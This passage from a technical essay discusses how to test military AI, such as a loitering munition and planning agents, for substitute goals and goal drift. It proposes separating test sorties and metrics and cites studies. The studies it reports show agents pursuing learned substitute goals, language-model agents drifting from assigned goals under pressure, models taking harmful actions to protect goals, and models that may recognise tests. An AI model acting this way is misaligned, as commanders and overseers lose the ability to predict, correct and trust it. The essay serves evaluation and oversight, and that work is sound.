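Suppose analysts replay the run without the new intelligence report and the agent leaves the priorities alone. They would then know that the report caused the change, but the change may still be wrong. The agent could have read the report correctly and drawn a conclusion the commander would have rejected. To tell adaptation from drift, the analysts need to know what the commander would have wanted done in light of the report. Richard and colleagues find no established criterion for this in current testing practice. With the munition, the analysts can look up which vehicle the commander designated, but for the coordination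 agent, someone would have to write down in advance which developments justify a change of priorities.

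## Designing tests that separate the intended goal from its substitutes

An analyst who investigates a single wrong attack has to make do with whatever happened on that sortie. Testers can instead set up the situations that would show which objective a weapon is pursuing, which ordinary test sorties seldom contain. The work takes five steps:

1. List everything that always accompanied success in training.
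2. Turn each item into a candidate substitute objective.
3. Build situations in which the candidate and the intended objective call for different actions.
4. Check that the system is able to act correctly in those situations.
5. Run enough trials to support the claim in the test report.

### From training records to test sorties

Testers need the training records for the first step, because a system can only pick up regularities that were present when it learned. In the munition's records, the designated vehicle always had the only active radar. Suppose it was also always the largest vehicle in the area, stood on a road and stayed at the position the commander had reported. Each of these four regularities is a candidate for a substitute goal that the munition may have learned.

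| Always true in training | Candidate substitute | Separating situation |
|---|---|---|
| The designated vehicle had the only active radar | Attack the emitter | It is silent and another vehicle is transmitting |
| It was the largest vehicle | Attack the largest vehicle | A larger truck stands nearby |
| It stood on a road | Attack the vehicle on the road | It is in a field and another vehicle is on the road |
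| It stayed at the reported position | Attack whatever is at that position | It has moved and another vehicle has taken its place |

Shah and colleagues call such regularities "fixed" features and point out that training always has many of them. Some are so constant that nobody thinks to write them down. In one of their hypothetical examples, a scheduling assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic that its user meets her friends in restaurants, and it keeps booking tables after she starts to prefer video calls. For a munition trained on a desert range in peacetime, the equivalents might be working satellite navigation and the absence of civilian traffic.

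The list should also include substitute goals that the network may have learned in earlier rounds of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then retrained many of them on a different object. The retrained agents still favoured features of the first object, even those the second one lacked. If the munition's developers had started from a network built for a radar-hunting drone, "attack the emitter" would belong on the list however carefully they had designed their own training.

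The third step needs an exact definition of what separates two objectives. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives one for game levels. A level distinguishes a substitute goal from the true one if at least one of the best strategies for the substitute falls more than a set amount short of the best possible score on the true goal. This condition is weak because other best strategies for the substitute may still score well on the true goal. If the designated vehicle and one other are both transmitting, a munition that hunts emitters might attack either, so a hit on the designated vehicle is little evidence that the munition was pursuing the intended goal. Testers should look for situations in which every good way of pursuing the substitute fails the true goal.

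Each vehicle in the munition's search area falls into one of four cells.

| | Transmitting | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Designated** | A and B both attack | A attacks, B ignores it |
| **Not designated** | A ignores it, B attacks | A and B both ignore it |

The original 300 sorties filled only the top left and bottom right cells. A good separating sortie fills the other two by keeping the designated vehicle silent and putting a transmitter on another vehicle. If testers only switched off the designated vehicle's radar, B would find no emitter and hold fire, and scorers would record a missed target, which a poor seeker could also cause. If they removed the designated vehicle and left only the emitter, B would attack it, but a munition that never attacked anything would pass. With both vehicles present, testers can distinguish a correct attack, a wrong attack and a missed target.

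The fourth step is to avoid mistaking a lack of ability for a wrong objective. If the silent vehicle is under trees where no seeker could recognise it, the sortie does not test which vehicle the munition would choose. Testers can check the seeker's recorded labels to confirm that it recognises the vehicle with its radar off. They should also pair each separating sortie with a control that uses the same vehicles, positions and terrain but has the transmitter on the designated vehicle. If the munition hits the right vehicle in the controls and the wrong one in the separating sorties, the difference is due to the transmitter's position.

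### How many separating sorties to fly

Over 20 separating sorties, version B would on average attack the wrong vehicle 19 times and hold fire once, while version A would never attack the wrong vehicle. Two sorties are almost always enough to catch B, since its chance of completing both without a wrong attack is 1 in 400.

Showing that a munition is not like B takes longer. Counting only separating sorties, the table gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when none of n sorties fails. It uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the 3/n approximation is too rough for small n. The last column multiplies the bound by 20%, the share of separating cases in the field.

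| Separating sorties without a wrong attack | Upper bound on wrong attacks in separating cases | As a share of all field sorties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 9% |
| 20 | 14% | 2.8% |
| 59 | 5% | 1% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.2% |

The larger numbers matter because a munition may follow a substitute objective only some of the time. Suppose it turns towards an emitter only when the signal is unusually strong, which happens in 5% of separating sorties. It then has a 36% chance of completing 20 of them without a wrong attack. Twenty sorties are therefore ample for rejecting the claim that the munition routinely attacks emitters, but too few to show that it hardly ever does.

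Testers can check for all four candidate substitutes in the same sortie. They can use a designated vehicle that is silent, small, off the road and away from its reported position, and give each of the four opposite features to a different vehicle. Whichever vehicle the munition attacks then suggests which substitute it is following. This arrangement would miss an objective that combines features, such as "attack a large emitter", so on some sorties one vehicle should have several of them.

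### The coin, the mazes and the keys

Langosco and colleagues used this kind of test on their coin-collecting agent. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin at random, they found that the agent was heading for the end of the level rather than for the coin.

Some agents that ignore the coin will still bump into it, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the original agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Weapons testers need a similar baseline. With five vehicles in the area, a munition that picked one at random would hit the designated vehicle in a fifth of its attacks, so four hits in 20 would not be evidence that it was partly following the commander's designation.

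In the first of two maze experiments, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. It kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but until the region was quite large, the agents still relied on location even though it had become an unreliable guide.

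The target in the second maze was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about the colour or the shape, which the training reward did not specify. The munition's failure definition avoids this ambiguity by specifying one vehicle for each sortie.

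A substitute can also be a means to the intended goal, as in the keys experiment. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It occasionally tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. A tester who lists only what accompanied success, and not the steps that led to it, would miss this kind of substitute.

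Small changes to training sometimes removed the fault. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find them everywhere. The share of altered levels needed varies by task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar tasks and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the two goals from 0.001% to 10%. In two tasks, including a version of keys and chests, agents trained in the standard way pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where a dish normally marked the position of the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this.

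They also prove that training cases that distinguish the two goals may have no effect if they are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels distinguishes the goals. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most α on average, because it scores full marks on all the other levels. If training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with that policy. Testers of the munition can therefore conclude little from a developer's assurance that training "included some silent targets" unless they know the share, and they should fly the separating sorties anyway.

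### Simplified Atari games

The experiments so far used games that researchers had modified to produce the fault. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) instead took agents trained on standard Atari games, then altered the games by changing values in memory while they ran. In Pong, the computer's paddle moves up or down to follow the ball, so its position shows the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents relied on the opponent's paddle, even though maps of what influenced their decisions also highlighted the ball. Blüml and colleagues made a version in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, a change that should not affect a player who watches the ball.

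Most of the changes made the games easier, as a way of checking ability. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one change stopped all the cars. About 130 people learned one game each for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and an altered version. Their scores were clearly higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, while the deep-learning agents' scores fell in most of the games. Even IMPALA, the agent that handled the changes best, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15, although its average across a wider set of alterations remained above that of expert human players.

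This is good evidence that high scores in training can rest on shortcuts and that people and machines learn different things from the same game, but it is weaker evidence of goal failure. Making a game easier rules out difficulty as the reason for a lower score, but the agent may still fail because the altered game is unfamiliar. A network that stops working because the picture has changed has a capability failure. The result from Kangaroo looks more like a wrong goal. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey, and Blüml and colleagues report that agents put fighting enemies ahead of the rescue. Weapons testers who use altered scenarios should therefore record what the system does when it fails, because a drop in the score alone will not distinguish the two kinds of failure.

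### Language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test language models in the same way. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square. They mirrored, rotated and transposed the maps and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. The model did about equally well each time, so its behaviour did not depend on incidental features of the layout.

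The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so a tester who looked only at the success rate would have seen almost nothing wrong.

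In a third test, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This is not strictly a separating case, because both routes are correct, but it can reveal a preference too weak to show when acting on it has a drawback. Munition testers could similarly let the munition attack either of two vehicles that are identical except that only one is transmitting. A strong preference for the transmitting one would give testers an early warning without the munition having to attack a wrong target.

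For agents that work with text, the way a test presents a conflict can matter as much as the conflict itself. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) pairs a goal with a harmful action that the model must take to avoid losing that goal. It presents each pair in several forms, from a few lines of text to a simulated inbox, and lets the model respond with a single word, free text or actions in software. A military planning agent needs similarly varied tests. If it follows the commander's intent when a short question spells out the conflict, but not when the conflict is buried in a day's message traffic, the short question alone would miss the failure. Some models may also recognise the artificial version as a test.

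### Four ways to choose the cases

Testers can have experts list the cases. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests. Using a structured hazard analysis, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The method needs no simulator and mainly takes the time of people who know both the system and the battlefield. The guidebook warns that the results vary widely with the experts' skill. Experts are also likely to miss regularities that everyone takes for granted, which could easily include "the target's radar is on".

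Combinatorial designs cover combinations of listed factors with few tests. Ten yes/no factors have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen sorties can include every combination of any two factors. If "the designated vehicle is transmitting" and "another vehicle is transmitting" are both on the list, at least one of the six sorties has the first false and the second true, and B has a 95% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle on that sortie. Testers would then need to repeat it, because a single wrong attack could be a misidentification. The design requires some statistical expertise but saves a great many flights. However, it covers only the factors on the list. If the plan has a single factor for "radar on or off", testers will probably put the radar on the target every time. A design that covers pairs can also miss a substitute that shows only when three conditions coincide.

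In randomised simulation, a computer varies the conditions and can run far more cases than testers can fly on a range. Suppose the simulator switches the radar on each of three vehicles on or off at random. In a quarter of the runs, the designated vehicle is silent and exactly one other is transmitting, so 10,000 runs contain about 2,500 cases that clearly separate the target from the radar signal. If the programmer attached the radar to the target, no run would separate them. The guidebook lists the computing power and the expert work of choosing realistic ranges for the conditions as drawbacks, and warns of unintended bias in the randomisation. It treats simulation as a complement to live testing, so any wrong attack found in simulation still needs to be confirmed on the test range.

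Adversarial search looks for the cases in which a system does worst. Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for high regret, which is the best achievable score minus the system's score. Searching for low scores instead would waste effort on sorties that no munition could complete, such as those with the target inside a tunnel. A munition that ignores the silent designated vehicle has high regret because a better munition would have hit it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the search to choose training levels, but testers can use it to find test cases.

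Their strongest version could edit levels and knew the best achievable score exactly. It prevented the wrong goal in all three tasks even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The weaker versions show what the search can miss:

- A search that could only reuse levels it had already seen was no help when none of them was distinguishing. One that edited levels could succeed even then, but only if its edits were able to create distinguishing levels.
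- In keys and chests, the editing version did worse than ordinary random training when it had to estimate the best achievable score from experience. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the levels that mattered, so it underestimated what a good agent could do there.
- The method assumes that the score is right. If the munition's developers reward hits on emitters, B has almost no regret in separating cases, and the search will pass over them.

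Testers who distrust the developer's score can use another method in the guidebook, boundary search, which looks for places where small changes in the input lead to large changes in the output. Moving a transmitter from one truck to another would not affect version A's choice of target, but it would change version B's. Testers don't have to specify the correct vehicle for the search to find that jump. They do need a simulator realistic enough for the jump to appear, and someone still has to judge whether the change of target was wrong.

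These methods work best in combination. Starting with an expert list takes little effort, a combinatorial design can turn that list into a first set of flights, and testers can then search for cases the experts left out. Testers should also keep some of the separating cases from the developers, who may otherwise train on them and produce a system that passes without having learned the intended objective. Blüml and colleagues mention the same risk for their altered games.

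### What a substitute can survive

However many cases testers choose, more than one objective will fit all the results. Suppose ten yes/no features describe every possible sortie, giving 1,024 situations, and the munition is tested in 300 of them and acts correctly each time. It may be right or wrong in each of the other 724, so the number of different rules that fit the evidence is 2^724, which has more than 200 digits, and all but one of those rules are wrong in at least one situation.

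The same problem has a long history in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem. If an agent behaves optimally in a known environment, a reward R is consistent with its policy π exactly when, for every action a:

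(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^−1 R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The condition means that the agent would never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. Infinitely many reward functions can satisfy it. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy is then equally good.

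Amin and Singh distinguish between kinds of ambiguity. Some is harmless, such as doubling every reward, which changes no decision in any environment. The zero reward can never be excluded. The ambiguity that matters to a tester is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Each new environment adds constraints of the same form and can rule out some of these rewards.

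In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant watches Alice book two flights, and both times she chooses an expensive direct night flight over flights with a stop. She may dislike stops so much that she puts up with the night and the price, or she may like expensive night flights. Both explanations fit both bookings. Offering her a choice between a cheap direct flight by day and an expensive direct flight by night would show which is right.

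Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely needs only a small number of well-chosen experiments to learn the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a similar result for agents whose choices are partly random in a particular, mathematically convenient way. Observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments is enough to recover its reward up to a constant.

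These results support using separating cases, but they rest on strong assumptions. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally and that the experimenter knows every state that could matter to it. Arghal and colleagues consider such assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. The assumptions are also doubtful for the munition. If the testers describe each situation by the type and position of the vehicles but leave out their transmissions, no experiment will let them recover "attack the emitter" as the reward.

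A developer also can't rule out a substitute goal by showing that the training signal was correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

A test programme cannot establish that a munition has the intended objective in general, because other objectives would produce the same test results. Most of these alternatives are absurd, such as attacking the designated vehicle except when exactly three trucks face north, and there is no obvious reason training would produce them. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn substitutes that are simple and closely tied to success, so a good list of substitutes to test for starts with those.

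Some evidence suggests that behaviour outside training is orderly enough for a sample of tests to be informative. Brown and Young tested each of their 298 agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pairing, and recorded which object the agent reached first. They then used three quarters of the pairings to give each object a single score per agent. These scores correctly predicted the agent's usual choice in about 90% of the remaining pairings, although nothing in training had required the agents to be so consistent. However, the study used only small agents in small mazes.

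The ambiguity also matters much less when a munition fails the test. Suppose B attacks the emitter on 19 of 20 separating sorties and hits the designated vehicle in the matched controls. Many objectives could explain that pattern, but competent pursuit of "attack only the designated vehicle" could not. The developers can begin retraining without knowing which of the other objectives is correct.

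## What a goal-sensitive metric has to measure

Separating sorties show which vehicle a munition attacks when two objectives conflict. The programme then has to turn those results into a number that it can compare with a threshold and recalculate after every update. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the US military should judge an AI system's objectives separately from its reliability. One of their five proposed readiness criteria for combat AI is alignment, the degree to which a system's objectives and behaviour match the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that commanders set. In one of their examples, a loitering munition must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not search for targets outside its authorisation. Error rates and other evidence of reliability come under a different criterion.

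Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass on alignment if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. Version B would have passed after its 300 sorties, because none of them gave it an opportunity to violate one. The threshold therefore needs a metric that specifies which tests count.

### Five requirements

The metric has to use only separating cases, because A and B behave identically in all others. Including ordinary sorties would dilute the result, as it does in mean time between failures.

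A goal-sensitive metric also has to leave out cases that the system could not have handled. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, point out that a wrong response can come from perceiving objects badly, reasoning badly about them or choosing the wrong action. They conclude that testers cannot verify a system's decisions from mission results and black-box tests, which look only at inputs and outputs. Testers also need recordings from inside the system. Arghal and colleagues, working with language models, ran ordinary capability tests first because an agent that fails consistently may lack the ability rather than the goal.

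The metric should account for severity, because an attack on a civilian vehicle is worse than an attack on an enemy truck that the commander wanted to leave alone. It should also let testers compare the intended objective with named alternatives. Otherwise, they cannot distinguish a munition that hunts emitters from one that attacks vehicles at random. Testers must be able to repeat the measurement throughout the weapon's service life, so that a change in the number reflects a change in the weapon.

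The table compares the standard scores with these requirements.

| Score | Separating cases only | Allows for competence | Weighted by severity | Compares objectives | Repeatable in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | No | No | Partly | No | In matching conditions |
| Probability of correct identification | No | No | No | No | In matching conditions |
| Share of attacks that hit the designated vehicle | No | Partly | No | No | In matching conditions |

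Army programmes grade failures by their effect on the mission, not by whom they harm, so mean time between failures only partly meets the requirement to account for severity. The share of attacks that hit the designated vehicle excludes sorties on which the munition did not attack, but it still counts a wrong attack caused by misidentification, which is a capability failure.

### The goal-agreement rate

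A simple score that meets the first two requirements is the goal-agreement rate, G:

G = separating cases in which the system acts on the intended objective / separating cases that it could handle

Testers need to decide which cases the munition could handle. They can do this with a copy of the munition that developers have briefly retrained on other separating cases. Testers play the sensor recording from each sortie to the copy and count the sortie if the copy picks out the designated vehicle. If the munition turned away before that vehicle came into view, they can use the recording from the matched control sortie. Testers should not rely on the munition's own seeker labels, because if B's fault is in the label, its seeker will never label a silent designated vehicle correctly and every separating case would be excluded.

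Suppose testers fly 100 separating sorties, each with a silent designated vehicle, a transmitting vehicle and a third vehicle that is neither. On five, the recording is too poor to tell the vehicles apart, and the munition holds fire. That leaves 95 cases. Version A attacks the designated vehicle in all 95 and scores 1, while version B attacks it in none and scores 0.

Version C mixes the two objectives. It attacks the emitter when the signal is strong, which happens in 40% of separating cases, and otherwise attacks the designated vehicle. C therefore matches the intended objective in 57 of the 95 cases.

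| Measure | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures, counting missed targets | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Lower bound on mean time between wrong attacks | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Probability of correct identification | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Goal-agreement rate | 95/95 = 1 | 0/95 = 0 | 57/95 = 0.6 |
| Wrong attacks per 1,000 field sorties | 0 | 190 | 76 |

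The first three rows come from the original 300 sorties and are the same for all three versions. The last row follows from the goal-agreement rate if the munition attacks a wrong vehicle whenever it departs from the intended objective:

wrong attacks per sortie = s × p × (1 − G)

Here s is the share of field sorties that are separating cases, and p is the probability that the munition identifies its target. For C, this gives 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.4, or 7.6%.

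With 95 cases, testers can be 95% confident that A's true rate is at least 0.97 and that C's is between about 0.5 and 0.7. C scores 57 out of 57 when the signal is weak and 0 out of 38 when it is strong, but its average would be the same if it picked the emitter in a random 40% of cases. An enemy could lower C's rate from 0.6 to 0 by turning up the power on its decoys. Testers who used only weak transmitters would have scored C at 1. The test report should give the rate for each type of separating case as well as the total.

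### Weighting by harm

The basic rate treats all departures from the intended objective as equally bad. A weighted version compares the harm the munition did with the worst it could have done:

harm-weighted agreement = 1 − harm done / worst possible harm

Suppose the emitter is on an enemy truck in 85 of the 95 cases and on a civilian weather-radar truck in the other 10. The commander and a legal adviser assign 1 point of harm to hitting the enemy truck, 10 to hitting the civilian one and 0.2 to holding fire when the designated vehicle was recognisable. The worst possible total is 185 points.

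| Behaviour in the 95 cases | Goal-agreement rate | Harm-weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly attacks 10 enemy trucks | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Wrongly attacks all 10 civilian trucks | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Holds fire every time | 0 | 0.90 |
| Attacks the emitter every time (version B) | 0 | 0 |

A programme needs both the basic rate and the weighted rate, because the basic rate does not distinguish attacks on civilians from attacks on enemy trucks, and a munition that never attacks when objectives conflict scores well on the weighted rate. The weights are a value judgement, so the commander should set them before anyone knows the results.

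### Comparing objectives

The goal-agreement rate shows that B does not pursue the intended objective, but not which objective it pursues instead. To identify that objective, testers can score the same 95 cases under each candidate. Here, the loss under an objective is the share of cases in which the munition attacked something other than that objective's target. Under the intended objective, the loss is 1 − G. B's loss is 1 under "attack the designated vehicle" and 0 under "attack the emitter". A munition that picked one of the three vehicles at random would have a loss of about 0.67 under both.

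MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well an objective predicts a system's behaviour. For each level of success that a system could have at the objective, they find the most random way of behaving that achieves that level. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, such behaviour has the form:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected value of the action under the objective)

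If β is 0, the choice is random, and a larger β means more skill. They choose the β that best predicts what the system did and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing:

MEG = average of [log P(action taken) − log(1 / number of possible actions)]

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is calculated here with natural logarithms. In one example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and a random guess scores −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69.

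The measure does not change when all the values in an objective are doubled, and it is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect. Both properties are useful, but the published version also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the objective predicts that behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention a correction that makes the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. Weapons testers should use this correction, because without it B would score 0.41 on the commander's objective.

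The table applies both measures to the 95 cases, with the correction. The highest possible MEG with three vehicles is log 3, or 1.10.

| Munition | Loss, designated vehicle | Loss, emitter | MEG, designated vehicle | MEG, emitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| Version B | 1 | 0 | −0.41 | 1.10 |
| Version C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Picks a vehicle at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

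C scores close to zero on both objectives, even though it follows an exact rule. If testers added the objective "attack strong emitters, otherwise the designated vehicle" to their list, C would score 1.10 on that objective. MacDermott and colleagues also describe a version that searches a class of objectives for the one that predicts best. It might find C's rule if the class included objectives that depend on signal strength.

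The paper tests MEG in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the goal area grew, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for the goal. For the same reason, a separating sortie with five vehicles provides more evidence than one with two.

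MEG depends heavily on the situations and outcomes that testers choose. On the original 300 sorties, A, B and C would all score 1.10 on both objectives whenever they attacked. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can change with conditions, and that it may be misleadingly low if testers leave out the outcome a system is pursuing. MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is feasible in a simulator but expensive on a range. The calculation may be impractical for complex systems. For the munition, the loss table contains nearly the same information and is much easier to explain to a commander.

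### Allowing for ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

To estimate the best score, the researchers split a task into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy.

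Most of the models tested, all released by early 2025, did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not make full use of its abilities.

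Goal-directedness differs from ordinary performance. In a task that required planning and building two towers of similar height, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building when that was the whole task, but no better than the others at the combined task, so they scored lower.

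For the munition, suppose a hit on the designated vehicle in a separating sortie scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Choosing among the three vehicles at random would average 0.33, and the highest average the seeker allows is 0.95. Version A then has a goal-directedness of 1, C has 0.38 and B has −0.54. A munition with the right objective but a seeker that allowed only 0.70 would also have a goal-directedness of 1, as it should, because a goal metric should not penalize a capability failure.

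But B's score of −0.54 doesn't show what B is attacking. A munition that picked any vehicle except the designated one would score the same. Everitt and colleagues measure only the goal in the instructions, not any other goal a model may have acquired in training. Their method also assumes that a system tries at least as hard on the separate parts as on the whole task. If it does not, the method underestimates its abilities and overestimates its goal-directedness.

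### Goal drift

The munition's goal-agreement rate should change only when developers retrain the munition, but software agents that keep a memory can change while in service. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO military organisations, and concluded that current testing "lacks a criterion for goal drift". They counted a practice only if the document made clear what it examined, at which stage of the system's life and against what criterion.

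They explain that established methods judge behaviour against an objective that testers fix when they design the test. An agent that works on a long task breaks its objective into smaller goals and revises them as the situation changes. Commanders want it to do this, so a changed goal is not in itself a fault. Existing monitoring mostly tracks whether the input data have changed, and testers usually retest only when someone declares a new software version, so an agent can drift without triggering an alert or a retest. Researchers have proposed several measures of drift, but none is standard.

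The review covered only public documents, and Richard and colleagues acknowledge that classified programmes may have filled the gap. They also inferred most of the difficulties from how agents and test methods work, without running tests of their own. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a criterion for drift would be useful to every military that buys such agents, and there is little reason to keep the basic idea secret.

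Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. They told a language model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal or the other, so every purchase was a separating case. The model then received emails and news that favoured the other goal, but no instruction to change. They compared each run with a baseline run without this pressure:

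drift through action = share of budget invested according to the goal in the baseline − the same share under pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, drift is 0.2. If it rises, drift is zero. The baseline helps account for competence, since a model that invests badly even without pressure does not count as drifting.

When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the stated goal and ignore the other greatly reduced drift. In a harder test, the model had to pursue the other goal temporarily and then switch back. This test also measured drift through inaction, the extra share of the final portfolio that stayed in the wrong stocks. It was consistently higher than drift through action. A military agent could make the same error by assigning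 new drones correctly after a change of orders but leaving earlier ones on their old targets.

Arike and colleagues tested models from 2024 and advised against using their test to compare later ones, because the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already showed almost no drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues confirmed this in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), where newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when the newer models took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. Some of the others identified the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, but did not sell the wrong ones.

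An agent may score perfectly when it starts each test with an empty memory, yet go wrong in service when it inherits another agent's log. Testers should therefore repeat the separating cases with the memory the agent has in service, and include some handovers from agents that have gone wrong.

Menon and colleagues also changed the formula to score only the current portfolio, whereas Arike and colleagues added up investments over the whole run. The newer score can therefore return to zero if the model recovers, and it shows late drift sooner. For example, an agent that agreed with the intended objective in 98% of cases for 100 days and in 50% for the next ten would still have a cumulative rate of about 94%.

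Their second experiment used a measure that would also suit an agent ranking military tasks. A model ordered the queue in a simulated emergency room, and drift was the share of patient pairs that it put in the wrong order according to its instructions. Five military tasks make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring tasks in a correctly ordered list would give a drift of 0.1, and reversing the whole list would give 1.

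*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists drift velocity, the change in deviation from one step to the next, as a way to distinguish harmless adaptation from dangerous drift. Speed alone is a poor guide for a military agent, because a commander's new order should change its behaviour at once, while a slow slide away from the commander's intent may be dangerous. Researchers also disagree on what "goal drift" means, so a test report should state which definition it uses. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term for a temporary subgoal that displaces the overall goal, as when an agent that checks other agents' work rejects correct answers because it accepts only those beyond doubt.

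For systems in service, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, including its starting memory, and periodically giving it a sample of the inputs the fielded system has received. If the two behave differently, something has changed. The comparison cannot show whether the change was justified, because the fielded system may have learned of a new order that the copy never received.

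### Distance between an order and its interpretation

A planning agent receives orders in ordinary language and can misinterpret them before it does anything. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes testing for this before deployment. Operators write typical instructions and record what they mean by each. A red team, a group that plays the adversary, then adds misleading context such as false intelligence. Testers compare the agent's interpretation with the recorded meaning and calculate an Interpretive Alignment Score (IAS):

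IAS = 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning

The distance ranges from 0 (the same meaning) to 1 (a completely different meaning). The agency that buys the system sets a minimum score. During missions, the Control Quality Score is the lowest of six scores, including this one.

Writing down the intended meaning before the test is a good idea because it prevents anyone from adjusting the meaning to fit the result. But the score averages over all instructions. If 20% of them were separating instructions and the agent completely misread every one, it could still score 0.8, which is above the proposed alert level of 0.7. The distance is also hard to define. "Attack vehicle 7" and "attack vehicle 17" are nearly identical as text, but confusing them could kill the wrong people. Testers could reduce both problems by giving separating instructions their own score and basing the distance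 on the harm that a misreading would cause.

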